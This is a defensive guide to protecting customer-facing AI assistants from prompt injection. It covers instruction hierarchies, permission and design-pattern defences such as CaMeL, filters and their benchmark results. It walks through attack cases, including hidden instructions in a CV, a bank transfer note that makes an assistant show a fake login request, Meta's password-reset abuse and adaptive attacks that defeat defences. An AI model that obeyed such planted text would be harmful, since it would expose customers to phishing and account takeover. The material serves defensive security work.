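# Protecting customer-facing AI assistants from prompt injection: filters, session and memory limits, and detection of unusual usage

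## What a customer-facing assistant is and how prompt injection works

A customer-facing assistant is a chat system that a company offers its customers. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Banks, shops and airlines use such assistants to answer questions, look up accounts and sometimes carry out small transactions. The company that deploys the assistant, called the operator, usually rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The operator then controls the instructions, data and software around the model but has little or no say in how the provider trained it.

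Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. The attacker can write it in ordinary sentences, without needing a stolen password or a program.

### The path of one message

When a bank customer types "Why did you charge me twice on Tuesday?", the bank's application first assembles a context, which is all the text the model is given for one reply. The context usually starts with the operator's instructions, which describe the assistant's job, the subjects it must avoid, and the tools it may ask for. The earlier turns of the conversation come next, each made up of one customer message and the reply to it. The application also adds the new message and any records it has retrieved, which here might include the customer's recent transactions and a help page on pending payments.

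The model produces text from this, either a reply or a tool call. A tool call is a request in an agreed format for the application to do something, such as fetch the details of one payment or open a dispute. The model cannot access the bank's systems directly. The application decides whether to run the call and, if it does, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. After one or more rounds, the model writes an answer and the application sends it to the customer. The operator can place a filter at any of these hand-overs. A filter is a check outside the main model that allows, blocks or flags an input, an output or a tool call.

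The text an assistant receives comes from very different people, but it reaches the model as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), this stream contains instructions, customer messages, dialogue history, retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. Labels mark which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool, but the labels are themselves tokens in the same stream.

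The model also keeps nothing between calls. When the customer writes again, "And the one on Friday?", the model retains no trace of Tuesday. The conversation seems continuous only because the application sends the history back with each new message. (Some providers will store the history on the operator's behalf, but the text still has to go back into the context.)

A session is one continuous conversation whose earlier turns go back into the context with each new turn. A hostile sentence that enters at turn two therefore returns at every later turn of the session. Persistent memory, which is information that the application keeps after a session ends and puts into the context of later ones, can carry the sentence into those sessions too. The application chooses what to resend, so the operator can shorten, clean or drop the history. Anyone else who can alter the stored history can also alter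 the model's input.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the user types the attack. Suppose a furniture shop instructs its assistant to discuss only furniture. A customer tells the assistant that the rule no longer applies and asks for a poem about the sea, and the assistant writes one. The poem is harmless, but a customer could try the same method to get around the shop's refund rules.

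In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the assistant reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the standard example of a recruiter's system that scores each CV against the requirements of a job. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the system fetches the text itself.

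For a bank, the equivalent of the CV might be a payment note. Anyone who can send a customer a penny can include a short note that the customer's assistant will later read. In this case the person in the session is the victim, so limiting how many messages that person can send doesn't slow the attacker.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, a model that would refuse a plain request for insults might write them when a customer asks for a story about two rude parrots. This breaks the provider's rule, which would be the same in any other company's assistant, whereas the sea poem broke only the shop's rule. One message can break both kinds of rule, and the literature uses the terms loosely. Ye and colleagues, for instance, treat a jailbreak as prompt injection only when it impersonates a more privileged speaker. An operator reading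 a provider's test results should check whether the test measured jailbreaks or prompt injection, since good resistance to jailbreaks is weak evidence that a model will resist planted payment notes.

The software developer Simon Willison introduced the term "prompt injection" on a blog in September 2022. Willison (2025) defines it there as an attack on applications built on top of language models. According to David C, the vulnerability arises when developers of these applications join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. OWASP, a non-profit body that catalogues software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to such applications.

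### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack that web developers have known for nearly thirty years, but David C argued in the NCSC article of December 2025 that comparing the two is dangerous. SQL is the language in which applications query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, the application pastes it into a query, and the database runs it, which can give the attacker the whole database. As with the CV, something supplied as data ends up acting as an instruction.

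SQL injection can be prevented because a database engine distinguishes instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. Developers can therefore send the two separately, in a parameterised query. The engine receives a command with a placeholder, and the value that fills it can never become part of the command, whatever characters it contains. This protects against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

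A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. It takes the text so far, predicts a likely next token, adds it and repeats. The operator's rule and the line in the CV are both part of the text it predicts from. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and that the usual remedies (detecting attacks, training the model to prefer instructions over data, marking the data) all try to add this separation to a technology that lacks it.

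David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a privileged component into using its privileges on that party's behalf. The stranger who wrote the payment note cannot read the customer's account, but the bank's assistant can, so a note that steers the assistant lets the stranger use its access. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises operators to design on the assumption that someone will confuse it. That means asking what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the assistant has, constraining those actions with conventional software, and keeping language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

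David C hedges the argument ("very possible", "a good chance"), and the hedge seems right. Nothing about next-token prediction prevents a model from learning to discount instructions in a CV very reliably. But the argument does rule out the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. This matters because an attacker who chooses the inputs and can keep trying can exploit even very rare failures.

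Even a clean separation of instructions from data would not be enough to protect an assistant, because a customer's message is both an instruction and untrusted. Unlike a database, which never has to carry out instructions entered in a form field, an assistant is meant to do what customers ask, within limits. The operator therefore also needs the model to rank one party's instructions above another's.

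### Training a model to rank instructions

Researchers and vendors commonly report their results as three rates. The detection rate is the share of attacks that a filter or monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

The easiest defence is to mark untrusted text inside the context by putting it between delimiters, labelling it as data, or repeating the operator's instructions after it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such marks as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. Repeating the instructions helps modestly against direct attacks but does not address indirect ones, according to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026). The security vendor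 Reco tried a planted instruction on a sales assistant running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The assistant had instructions to treat the fields of customer records as passive data and to flag any commands in them, but it followed the planted command and looked up an unrelated company's deals. This is a single case from a company that sells protection, but it is enough to show that a model can break a written rule.

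Providers can go further, because they control the training. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of priority among the parties whose text reaches the model. In OpenAI's current version the provider's system message comes first, then the message from the developer (the operator), then the user's message, then the output of tools. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule exactly. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the replies that the *i*-th party's instructions allow, counting down from the top. Then *B*ᵢ is the overlap of *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ if they overlap, and otherwise *B*ᵢ is *B*ᵢ₋₁. Suppose the furniture shop allows only replies about furniture. A customer who asks for answers in French gets replies about furniture in French, since the two sets overlap. If a customer asks only for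 a poem about the sea, the sets don't overlap, so the model should ignore that request.

To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini simple tasks, each with a high-priority instruction, a slot for a conflicting low-priority message, and a short program to grade the reply. A second model, without safety guardrails, wrote the conflicting messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised them based on the results, within a fixed budget. Some tasks only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as failure. A version trained without these tasks refused many more harmless requests.

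Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. A more telling test used 127 paid people who could refine their attacks as they went, usually for a share of a $510 bounty. They beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, or 7.1% when a second model also checked its output. Counted per attempt, the retrained model's failure rate was only 0.4%, because the attackers averaged 52 attempts per task. Anyone who quotes an attack success rate should therefore also give the number of attempts. The training also made the model slightly less useful in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

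An operator who rents a model cannot repeat this training, but can choose a model that has had it and put each text in its proper role, keeping customers' words and retrieved records out of the operator's own instructions. Operators who run open models can expect less protection. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which open models scored about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed.

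Ye and colleagues offer an explanation for why the ranking sometimes fails. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. On real conversations, the classifiers also responded to style, and they followed style over the label when the two conflicted. The model internally represents text that sounds like a given speaker as that speaker's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. If this explanation is right, a model can learn the ranking well and still fail because it applies the right priority to the wrong speaker.

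### Building the separation into the model

One response is to make the label impossible to imitate. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the first step of a model's computation, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Tokens from instructions keep their usual numbers, while the model rotates the numbers for tokens from data by a quarter turn, pair by pair. The same word is then represented differently in every later layer depending on where it came from. The application decides which tokens are instructions and which are data, so no wording in a document can undo the rotation.

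After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, average attack success on one standard test fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, and on another from 14.7% to 4.9%. The comparison was fair because the unmodified models already had delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. But 28.1% is a high rate, the models were small (7 to 13 billion parameters), and the tests covered only single exchanges. Zverev and colleagues also assume that the role of each text is known in advance, as with the body of an email, and they leave general-purpose chatbots for later work.

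The most recent attempt, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (October 2026), wraps every instruction and every piece of data in a typed block with its own identifier. It trains the model to carry out an instruction only when an explicit call names the block that contains it. One of its two test models has 3 billion parameters. For operators choosing a commercial assistant in 2026, both designs are still at the research stage.

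### What commercial models achieve in 2026

Commercial models have improved a great deal this year, mostly through training against attacks. In April, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from 2025 on documents containing planted phishing links, advertisements and false error messages. OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out the planted task in 70% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31%. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack on its browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for the previous model.

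OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) covers the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. According to its figures, as relayed by Bao (鲍) in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, Sol scored 99.99% on tests of the instruction hierarchy and 97.13% on indirect injection, while Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80%.

These large gains weaken any claim that training cannot help, but they do not provide the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries provide against SQL injection. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, finding no successful attacks among them would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers do not choose their attacks at random. On indirect injection, Sol fell nearly three percentage points short of a perfect score and Luna more than four, which matters to an operator considering Luna, the smaller model.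 The tests are also becoming less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's newest models had already saturated the commonly used ones, and describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find harder cases.

Some attacks would work even if a model perfectly separated instructions from data. Geng and colleagues planted false claims, but no commands, in documents and asked a model questions that the documents answered. The undefended model repeated the false claims 81% of the time. A version trained to ignore planted instructions still repeated the claims 58% of the time, because the documents contained no planted instructions to ignore.

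Operators therefore put four kinds of controls around the model: limits on what the assistant can do, filters on its inputs and outputs, limits on how long conversations and memories persist, and monitoring for unusual usage.

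## Working out what an attack could do and limiting the assistant's powers

Limits on what an assistant can do come before the other controls because they still hold after an attack has got past the model and every filter. To set them, an operator has to know what an attacker would gain. The NCSC advises operators to imagine an attacker with direct access to every tool, and four questions turn that advice into a procedure:

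1. Who can put text into the context?
2. What can the assistant read?
3. What can it change, send or spend?
4. What is the worst result if an attacker held those powers directly, with no model in between?

### Answering the questions for a bank

The list of people who can put text into the assistant's context should include customers and everyone else whose words the application retrieves. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, name payment references, merchant data, support messages, uploaded documents, emails and staff notes as text that a financial assistant may read. Most of these fields existed before the assistant, and nobody designed them with a language model in mind.

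Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assess how a furniture retailer's chatbot could be attacked in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They rate the retailer's own help pages as a low risk because the company could trace an employee who planted malicious instructions there. The risk would be higher if the chatbot also read product reviews, since outsiders write them. Their main concern is the customer, who might try to return someone else's order or get the chatbot to give an embarrassing reply for a screenshot. A customer can also attack the chatbot accidentally by pasting in malicious text from a stranger.

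All later calculations use an invented bank with round numbers. Its assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, each from a different account and with six customer messages, for a total of 600,000 messages. One conversation in 1,000 is hostile, so there are 100 hostile conversations and 99,900 harmless ones a day. If the model resisted 98% of the hostile conversations, attackers would still steer it twice a day, or about 730 times a year. How much that matters depends on what the assistant has the power to do.

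| What the assistant can do | Worst result if an attacker did it directly |
|---|---|
| Read balances and transactions | The attacker sees one customer's finances, or every customer's if the assistant's access covers them all |
| Write replies in the bank's app | The customer trusts a phishing message and gives away a password |
| Freeze a card | The customer is abroad and cannot pay for anything |
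| Send a payment | The customer loses the money in the account |
| Change the contact email | The attacker resets the password and takes over the account |

The reply belongs in the table even though it involves no tool, because customers act on what they read. The bank may be able to remove some of the other rows. If few customers change their email address by chat, for example, it can leave that tool out and send them to the settings page, so it no longer has to protect the tool from attack. Meta chose to include such a tool in its assistant.

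### How attackers took over Instagram accounts

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*. People who had lost access to an Instagram account could ask it for a reset link by email. Attackers asked for reset links for other people's accounts and gave their own email addresses, and the system sent them the links. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that a video of the method showed the attacker first using a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the victim's home town. The accounts of the Obama White House and a senior official of the US Space Force briefly displayed pro-Iranian images.

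The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and that Meta discovered on 31 May. That is an average of at most about 450 accounts a day. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the state of Nebraska, Meta says it counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the number an upper bound, since some of those people may have been the rightful owners using the tool as intended. The starting date is less certain. Tangermann's *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that, according to Telegram messages, the weakness had existed for several months, which is hard to reconcile with a start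 in mid-April.

Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and put the affected accounts through a security check. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

Willison (2026) wrote that this attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, and Meta's explanation supports that view. Meta had built the tool to send reset links to people who asked for them, so the model was apparently still following its operator's instructions when it sent links to the attackers. According to Meta, the tool "functioned as intended", but a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the address matched the one on the account. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, instead compared such assistants to support staff whom a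 caller talks into granting access. That comparison would fit if Meta had instructed the model to accept only the address on file and the attackers had talked it out of doing so, but Meta mentions no such instruction.

The same attack would work without a language model if the assistant were replaced by a web form that asked for a username and an email address, then sent a link to whatever address was entered. A model that perfectly resisted injection would not have helped, nor would a filter reading the message, because an honest customer who has lost access to an old mailbox makes almost the same request. The information that distinguishes the customer from the thief is in Meta's database, and ordinary code can compare the address entered with the address on file exactly and every time.

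So the missing check belonged outside the model, whatever the attack is called. Meta's distinction between the tool and the code path helps locate the bug but is less useful for assessing the design. Meta had let an assistant for locked-out users trigger an action that handed over an account. For users without two-factor authentication, only a single check protected that account from strangers.

### How a two-cent transfer could turn a bank's assistant against its customer

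The attack on the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, involved no dangerous tool. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a security vendor that tested the assistant. In April 2026, they described sending a €0.02 transfer with an injection in the description field. When the customer asked the assistant for recent transactions, the application retrieved the description, and the model followed the injected instructions. It showed the customer what looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message is far more convincing than a phishing email because it appears inside the bank's app and can mention real transactions.

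This was a controlled demonstration. Bunq already had filters, but the text contained none of the usual attack phrases and looked like ordinary transaction data when checked on its own. The remedies Blue41 discussed with the bank included passing fewer untrusted fields to the model, separating data from instructions, restricting outbound links and monitoring for odd replies. Blue41 reports that it and Bunq then confirmed that the fixes worked. This account comes from Blue41, not the bank, and a security vendor has some interest in showing that existing filters fall short. But the attack is plausible, since it works the same way as the payment note in the earlier example.

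Every permission check would have passed here, because the customer was allowed to see the transactions and the assistant was allowed to reply. The bank can only limit which text from strangers reaches the model and what the reply can contain. For a question about spending totals, the application can drop the description field. For a list of recent payments, it can print the descriptions straight from the database, next to the model's text, so that the model never reads them. It can also remove any link that doesn't lead to the bank's own pages, though a reply could still ask the customer to type a password into the chat.

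### Moving decisions out of the model

Authorisation means deciding whether a given person may do a given thing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects its use around language models to the reference monitor, a computer security idea from the 1970s. A reference monitor checks every action against a policy. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to verify. In an assistant, it sits where the application receives a tool call. The model can request anything, but the monitor runs only what the policy allows.

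The tool's design matters as much as the check. Suppose the invented bank's tool for fetching transactions takes an account number as an argument. A customer might then get the model to supply someone else's number. If the tool takes no account number, and the application fills it in from the customer's login, nothing in the conversation can change it.

The same reasoning applies to service accounts. A service account is a login that belongs to the application itself, and developers often give it access to every customer's records because that is convenient. The assistant then becomes a confused deputy with access to the whole bank's data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an assistant never have more access than its user, and preferably less. If the assistant has only the customer's own permissions, a successful direct injection lets an attacker do roughly what they could already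 do by logging in. An attacker can still use an injection in a payment note to misuse those permissions against the customer who holds them.

Confirmation is meant to close that gap by having the application ask the customer to approve a payment before making it. The application should write this request itself, using the actual payee and amount in the tool call, because a model under an attacker's influence could describe the payment falsely. The request must also reach the account holder. A thief using the chat would confirm a password reset, so confirmation would have protected Instagram's users only if the request had gone to the address or phone number already on file.

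People also tire of approving actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded users approve unsafe actions without checking them, and that even careful users may miss data hidden in invisible characters. If the invented bank's assistant made three tool calls per conversation and the bank asked customers to confirm each one, they would see 300,000 requests a day, nearly all of them pointless. Confirmation works better for a few actions that customers recognise and cannot easily undo, such as paying someone new.

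A stricter remedy lowers the assistant's privileges to the level of the least trusted text it has read. Narisetty and colleagues take this from a model of data integrity that Biba published in 1977. Each text in the context has a trust level, for example 3 for the bank's instructions, 2 for the customer's messages and 1 for anything a stranger wrote. The conversation takes the lowest of these levels, and the application runs an action only if the conversation's level is at least the level that action requires. If paying a bill requires level 2, then once a stranger's payment note enters the context, the conversation falls to level 1 and the assistant cannot pay anyone, however the note is worded.

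This blocks the attack without having to detect it, but it can also block legitimate requests. Customers often ask about a transaction and then want to act on it, and at the invented bank, asking the question would disable the action. The bank can restore the privilege by getting the customer's approval through a trusted channel, or avoid the problem by keeping notes out of the context. It also has to label every text correctly. As Narisetty and colleagues point out, a customer's message counts as trusted even if the customer has pasted in a stranger's words, and in one published system unlabelled text counts as trusted too. Unlabelled text should instead get the lowest trust level.

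### Design patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar rule: once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that enforce the rule to different degrees by preventing the model from doing arbitrary tasks.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attack can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
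| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Pick a different action from the list | Requests outside the list fail |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email | The plan cannot depend on what the data contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document | Only some tasks divide this way |
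| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text and returns values the planner cannot see | Falsify those values | The planner cannot react to the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Falsify values inside the program | The program must anticipate the whole task |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the customer's message before the model writes the answer | Use text in the retrieved results | The answer cannot respond to the customer's wording |

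"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests two patterns for customer service, the action selector and context minimisation, which suit a setting where the customer may be the attacker. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give a huge discount. Under context minimisation, the model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The application then deletes the customer's message, including the demand for a discount. The model writes the reply, with the price, from only the query and its results.

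An action selector is even simpler, and it would handle many requests at the invented bank, such as showing recent payments, freezing a card or opening the page for changing an address. But it can't help customers with problems the developers didn't foresee, and companies that deploy a language model usually hope it will help with those too.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning; Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known attempt to keep more of that flexibility. It combines the dual model with a program and adds labels to the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a customer of the invented bank uploads a plumber's invoice and asks the assistant to pay it.

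A planning model receives only the customer's request. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that reads the invoice, extracts the payee and the amount, and sends the payment. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. To extract the payee and amount, the interpreter passes the invoice text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answers as variables and doesn't show them to the planning model, so an instruction planted in the invoice cannot add a second payment.

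The invoice could still name a false payee. CaMeL therefore attaches a label, called a capability, to each value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels. The bank could deny any payment whose payee came from an uploaded file until the customer approves it.

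CaMeL would not have solved either of the year's two cases. Its planner trusts the user's request, and in the Instagram case the user was the thief. Operators therefore need ordinary permissions to protect themselves from customers, and can add CaMeL to protect customers from third parties. CaMeL would not have helped in the Bunq case because its designers exclude attacks whose only result is misleading text, as Narisetty and colleagues note.

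The labels can also miss a document's influence on a value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) discusses a flaw of this kind that Garby and colleagues found in the interpreter. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a document mentions a debt. If the document doesn't mention one, the interpreter skips the change and the variable keeps its trusted label, even though its value now reveals that the document mentions no debt. Fixing this requires tracking every condition that could have affected a value, which makes the interpreter larger and harder to verify.

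Running several models costs money as well. Narisetty and colleagues cite the designers' figures, which show 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, or 35 times as many, on 17 tasks in which a model operated a computer, though chat needs far less planning than operating a computer.

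### What tests of these limits found in 2026

How usable an assistant remains under such limits depends heavily on its tasks. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues relay these figures from CaMeL's designers. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan. They built 60 tasks that all require one and also contain useful instructions from third parties, such as a message on a checkout page telling the shopper to log in first.

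CaMeL stopped every attack on these tasks but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Progent and DRIFT, which are more flexible, completed some. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task and updates as it goes. DRIFT draws up a plan and has a model judge departures from it. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an undefended assistant completed 53% of the tasks when not under attack, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. Progent cut completion to 7% and attack success to 1.7%; DRIFT cut them to 30% and 0.8%. Li and several colleagues also created DRIFT, so its lead calls for some caution. In November, Wang, Liu and colleagues reran the benchmark on two other models in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026). CaMeL again completed 0 of 60 tasks and let through 0 of 560 attacks.

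Progent did less well in the rerun. On GPT-4o-mini it reduced successful attacks from 282 to 66 of 560, but on the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B they rose from 180 to 510. A layer that only blocks tool calls should not help an attacker, so the increase probably comes from something in the reproduction rather than a general weakness of permission rules. Operators should still test a published defence on the model it will protect.

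Li and colleagues used a fixed attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated a harder test, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. A language model wrote an injection, was given only its success rate, listed possible reasons for its failures and revised it, for six rounds. The method needed no access to the assistant's code or model. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended assistant and 7.7% against Progent. Against DRIFT they succeeded 6.4% of the time, up from 2.6% for the fixed attack, perhaps because DRIFT relies on a model's judgement while it runs, which an attacker can influence.

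CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an injection does not help it get past CaMeL or their own system, ROPE, as long as the policies are right, because both systems check where a value came from rather than how the text is worded.

Attack success also depended on how specific the customer's request was. With no defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to a document ("do everything on my to-do list"), compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of more specific request. Under Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attack success stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. An operator can apply this finding by having the assistant ask the customer which action to take and never letting a document determine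 it.

Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent's weakest point, the model that writes its rules, by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that had already been approved. With a small open model running the assistant, Progent had reduced average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent is strong, because the disguise may have made the instruction too mild for the assistant to follow. The group also tried only one hand-written attack, and it builds security tools of this kind itself. Wang and colleagues used a language model to improve the code around an assistant step by step until only 17 of 560 attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, with no loss of completed tasks. But when they used a similar search to find new attacks against defences produced this way, it found 82, and 43 of these succeeded against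 all four of the defences they were tested on.

Average losses in usefulness can mislead a bank. In the tests by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. Nearly all of that loss came from office and team-messaging tasks. The assistant completed 31.9% of banking tasks with or without Progent, while the success rate of attacks on those tasks fell from 19.0% to 1.9%. The model was weak and the sample included only eight banking tasks, but the pattern agrees with the results on open-ended tasks, in that limits reduce usefulness least where the operator can predict what customers will ask for. The invented bank can predict most requests, so it can offer fixed actions with checks in ordinary code for the common ones, and prevent any step in which a model interprets a stranger's text from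 making payments.

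## Choosing, placing and tuning input and output filters

Limiting what an assistant can do does not prevent some attacks. In the Bunq demonstration, the attack would have passed every permission check, and the harm came from the wording of the reply. A filter can help by blocking hostile text before it reaches the model, or a bad reply before it reaches the customer. Filters range from a one-line length check to a second language model, and every kind misses many attacks.

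### Length rules and phrase lists

The simplest filters are ordinary code. A bank can reject messages over 2,000 characters, strip out invisible characters and refuse file types its assistant doesn't need. *Safeguard your generative AI workloads from prompt injections*, a guide that Amazon Web Services last updated in January 2025, suggests putting such rules in a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the application. These checks add almost no delay or cost. They don't recognise attacks, but they make them harder to hide.

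A phrase list flags text that matches known patterns, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern-matching part of an open-source filter on 8,276 attacks not used in its design. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections that lack the usual words. The payment note in the Bunq case was also a subtle injection. Paraphrases and attacks in other languages also get past phrase lists.

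Phrase lists can also flag honest customers. A customer who pastes in a suspicious message to ask the bank whether it is a scam may be quoting words on the list. Looser matching makes this worse. When Munirathinam added a detector that also matches synonyms, the false positive rate on 339 harmless prompts containing attack vocabulary rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that scores a text from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the attacks in the training data. The filter flags the text if the score passes a threshold, which the operator can set. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Many classifiers are free to download, and they add little delay because they are much smaller than the assistant's own model.

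The published scores of these filters are a poor guide to how they will perform in a particular assistant. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on the results of tool calls in two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo includes banking, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls with no attack present, so every alarm was false, then replayed them with planted attacks. A third test, BIPIA, uses emails, tables and code. The table gives results for five classifiers and one general-purpose model acting as a judge. Detection rates are measured at a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless items in the same test.

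| Filter | Harmless results flagged at the default threshold: AgentDojo / τ-bench | Attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate: AgentDojo / τ-bench / BIPIA |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 2.1% / 52.7% / 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 0.5% / 10.1% / 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta's larger version) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% / 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% / 46.2% | 72.2% / 15.2% / 4.0% |
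| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 82.2% / 100.0% / 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | not reported / 5.4% | 55.3% / 78.3% / 8.3% |

PIGuard gave its maximum score, 1.00, to a tool result containing only a notice that a password had been updated. Dropping everything it flagged would have stopped 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks. It does well on BIPIA because its developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. They also trained it on most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. It caught those attacks no more often than attacks that weren't in its training data (52.1% versus 55.8%). Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of tasks after training on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests.

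An operator should look for a classifier whose training texts have the same form as the texts it will check. A low false-positive rate on ordinary prose, such as ProtectAI v2's 1.2% on business emails, is little evidence of such a match. The operator can easily measure false positives without any attacks by running the filter over its own harmless tool results. Liu's classifiers read between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time, and most cut off anything longer, so an operator has to split long documents into overlapping pieces and check each one.

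Two other tests support Liu's finding. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on several collections of attacks and tested them on a collection left out of training. On one collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier missed 278 of 811 attacks, and in repeated runs every miss was an attack of a type absent from its training data.

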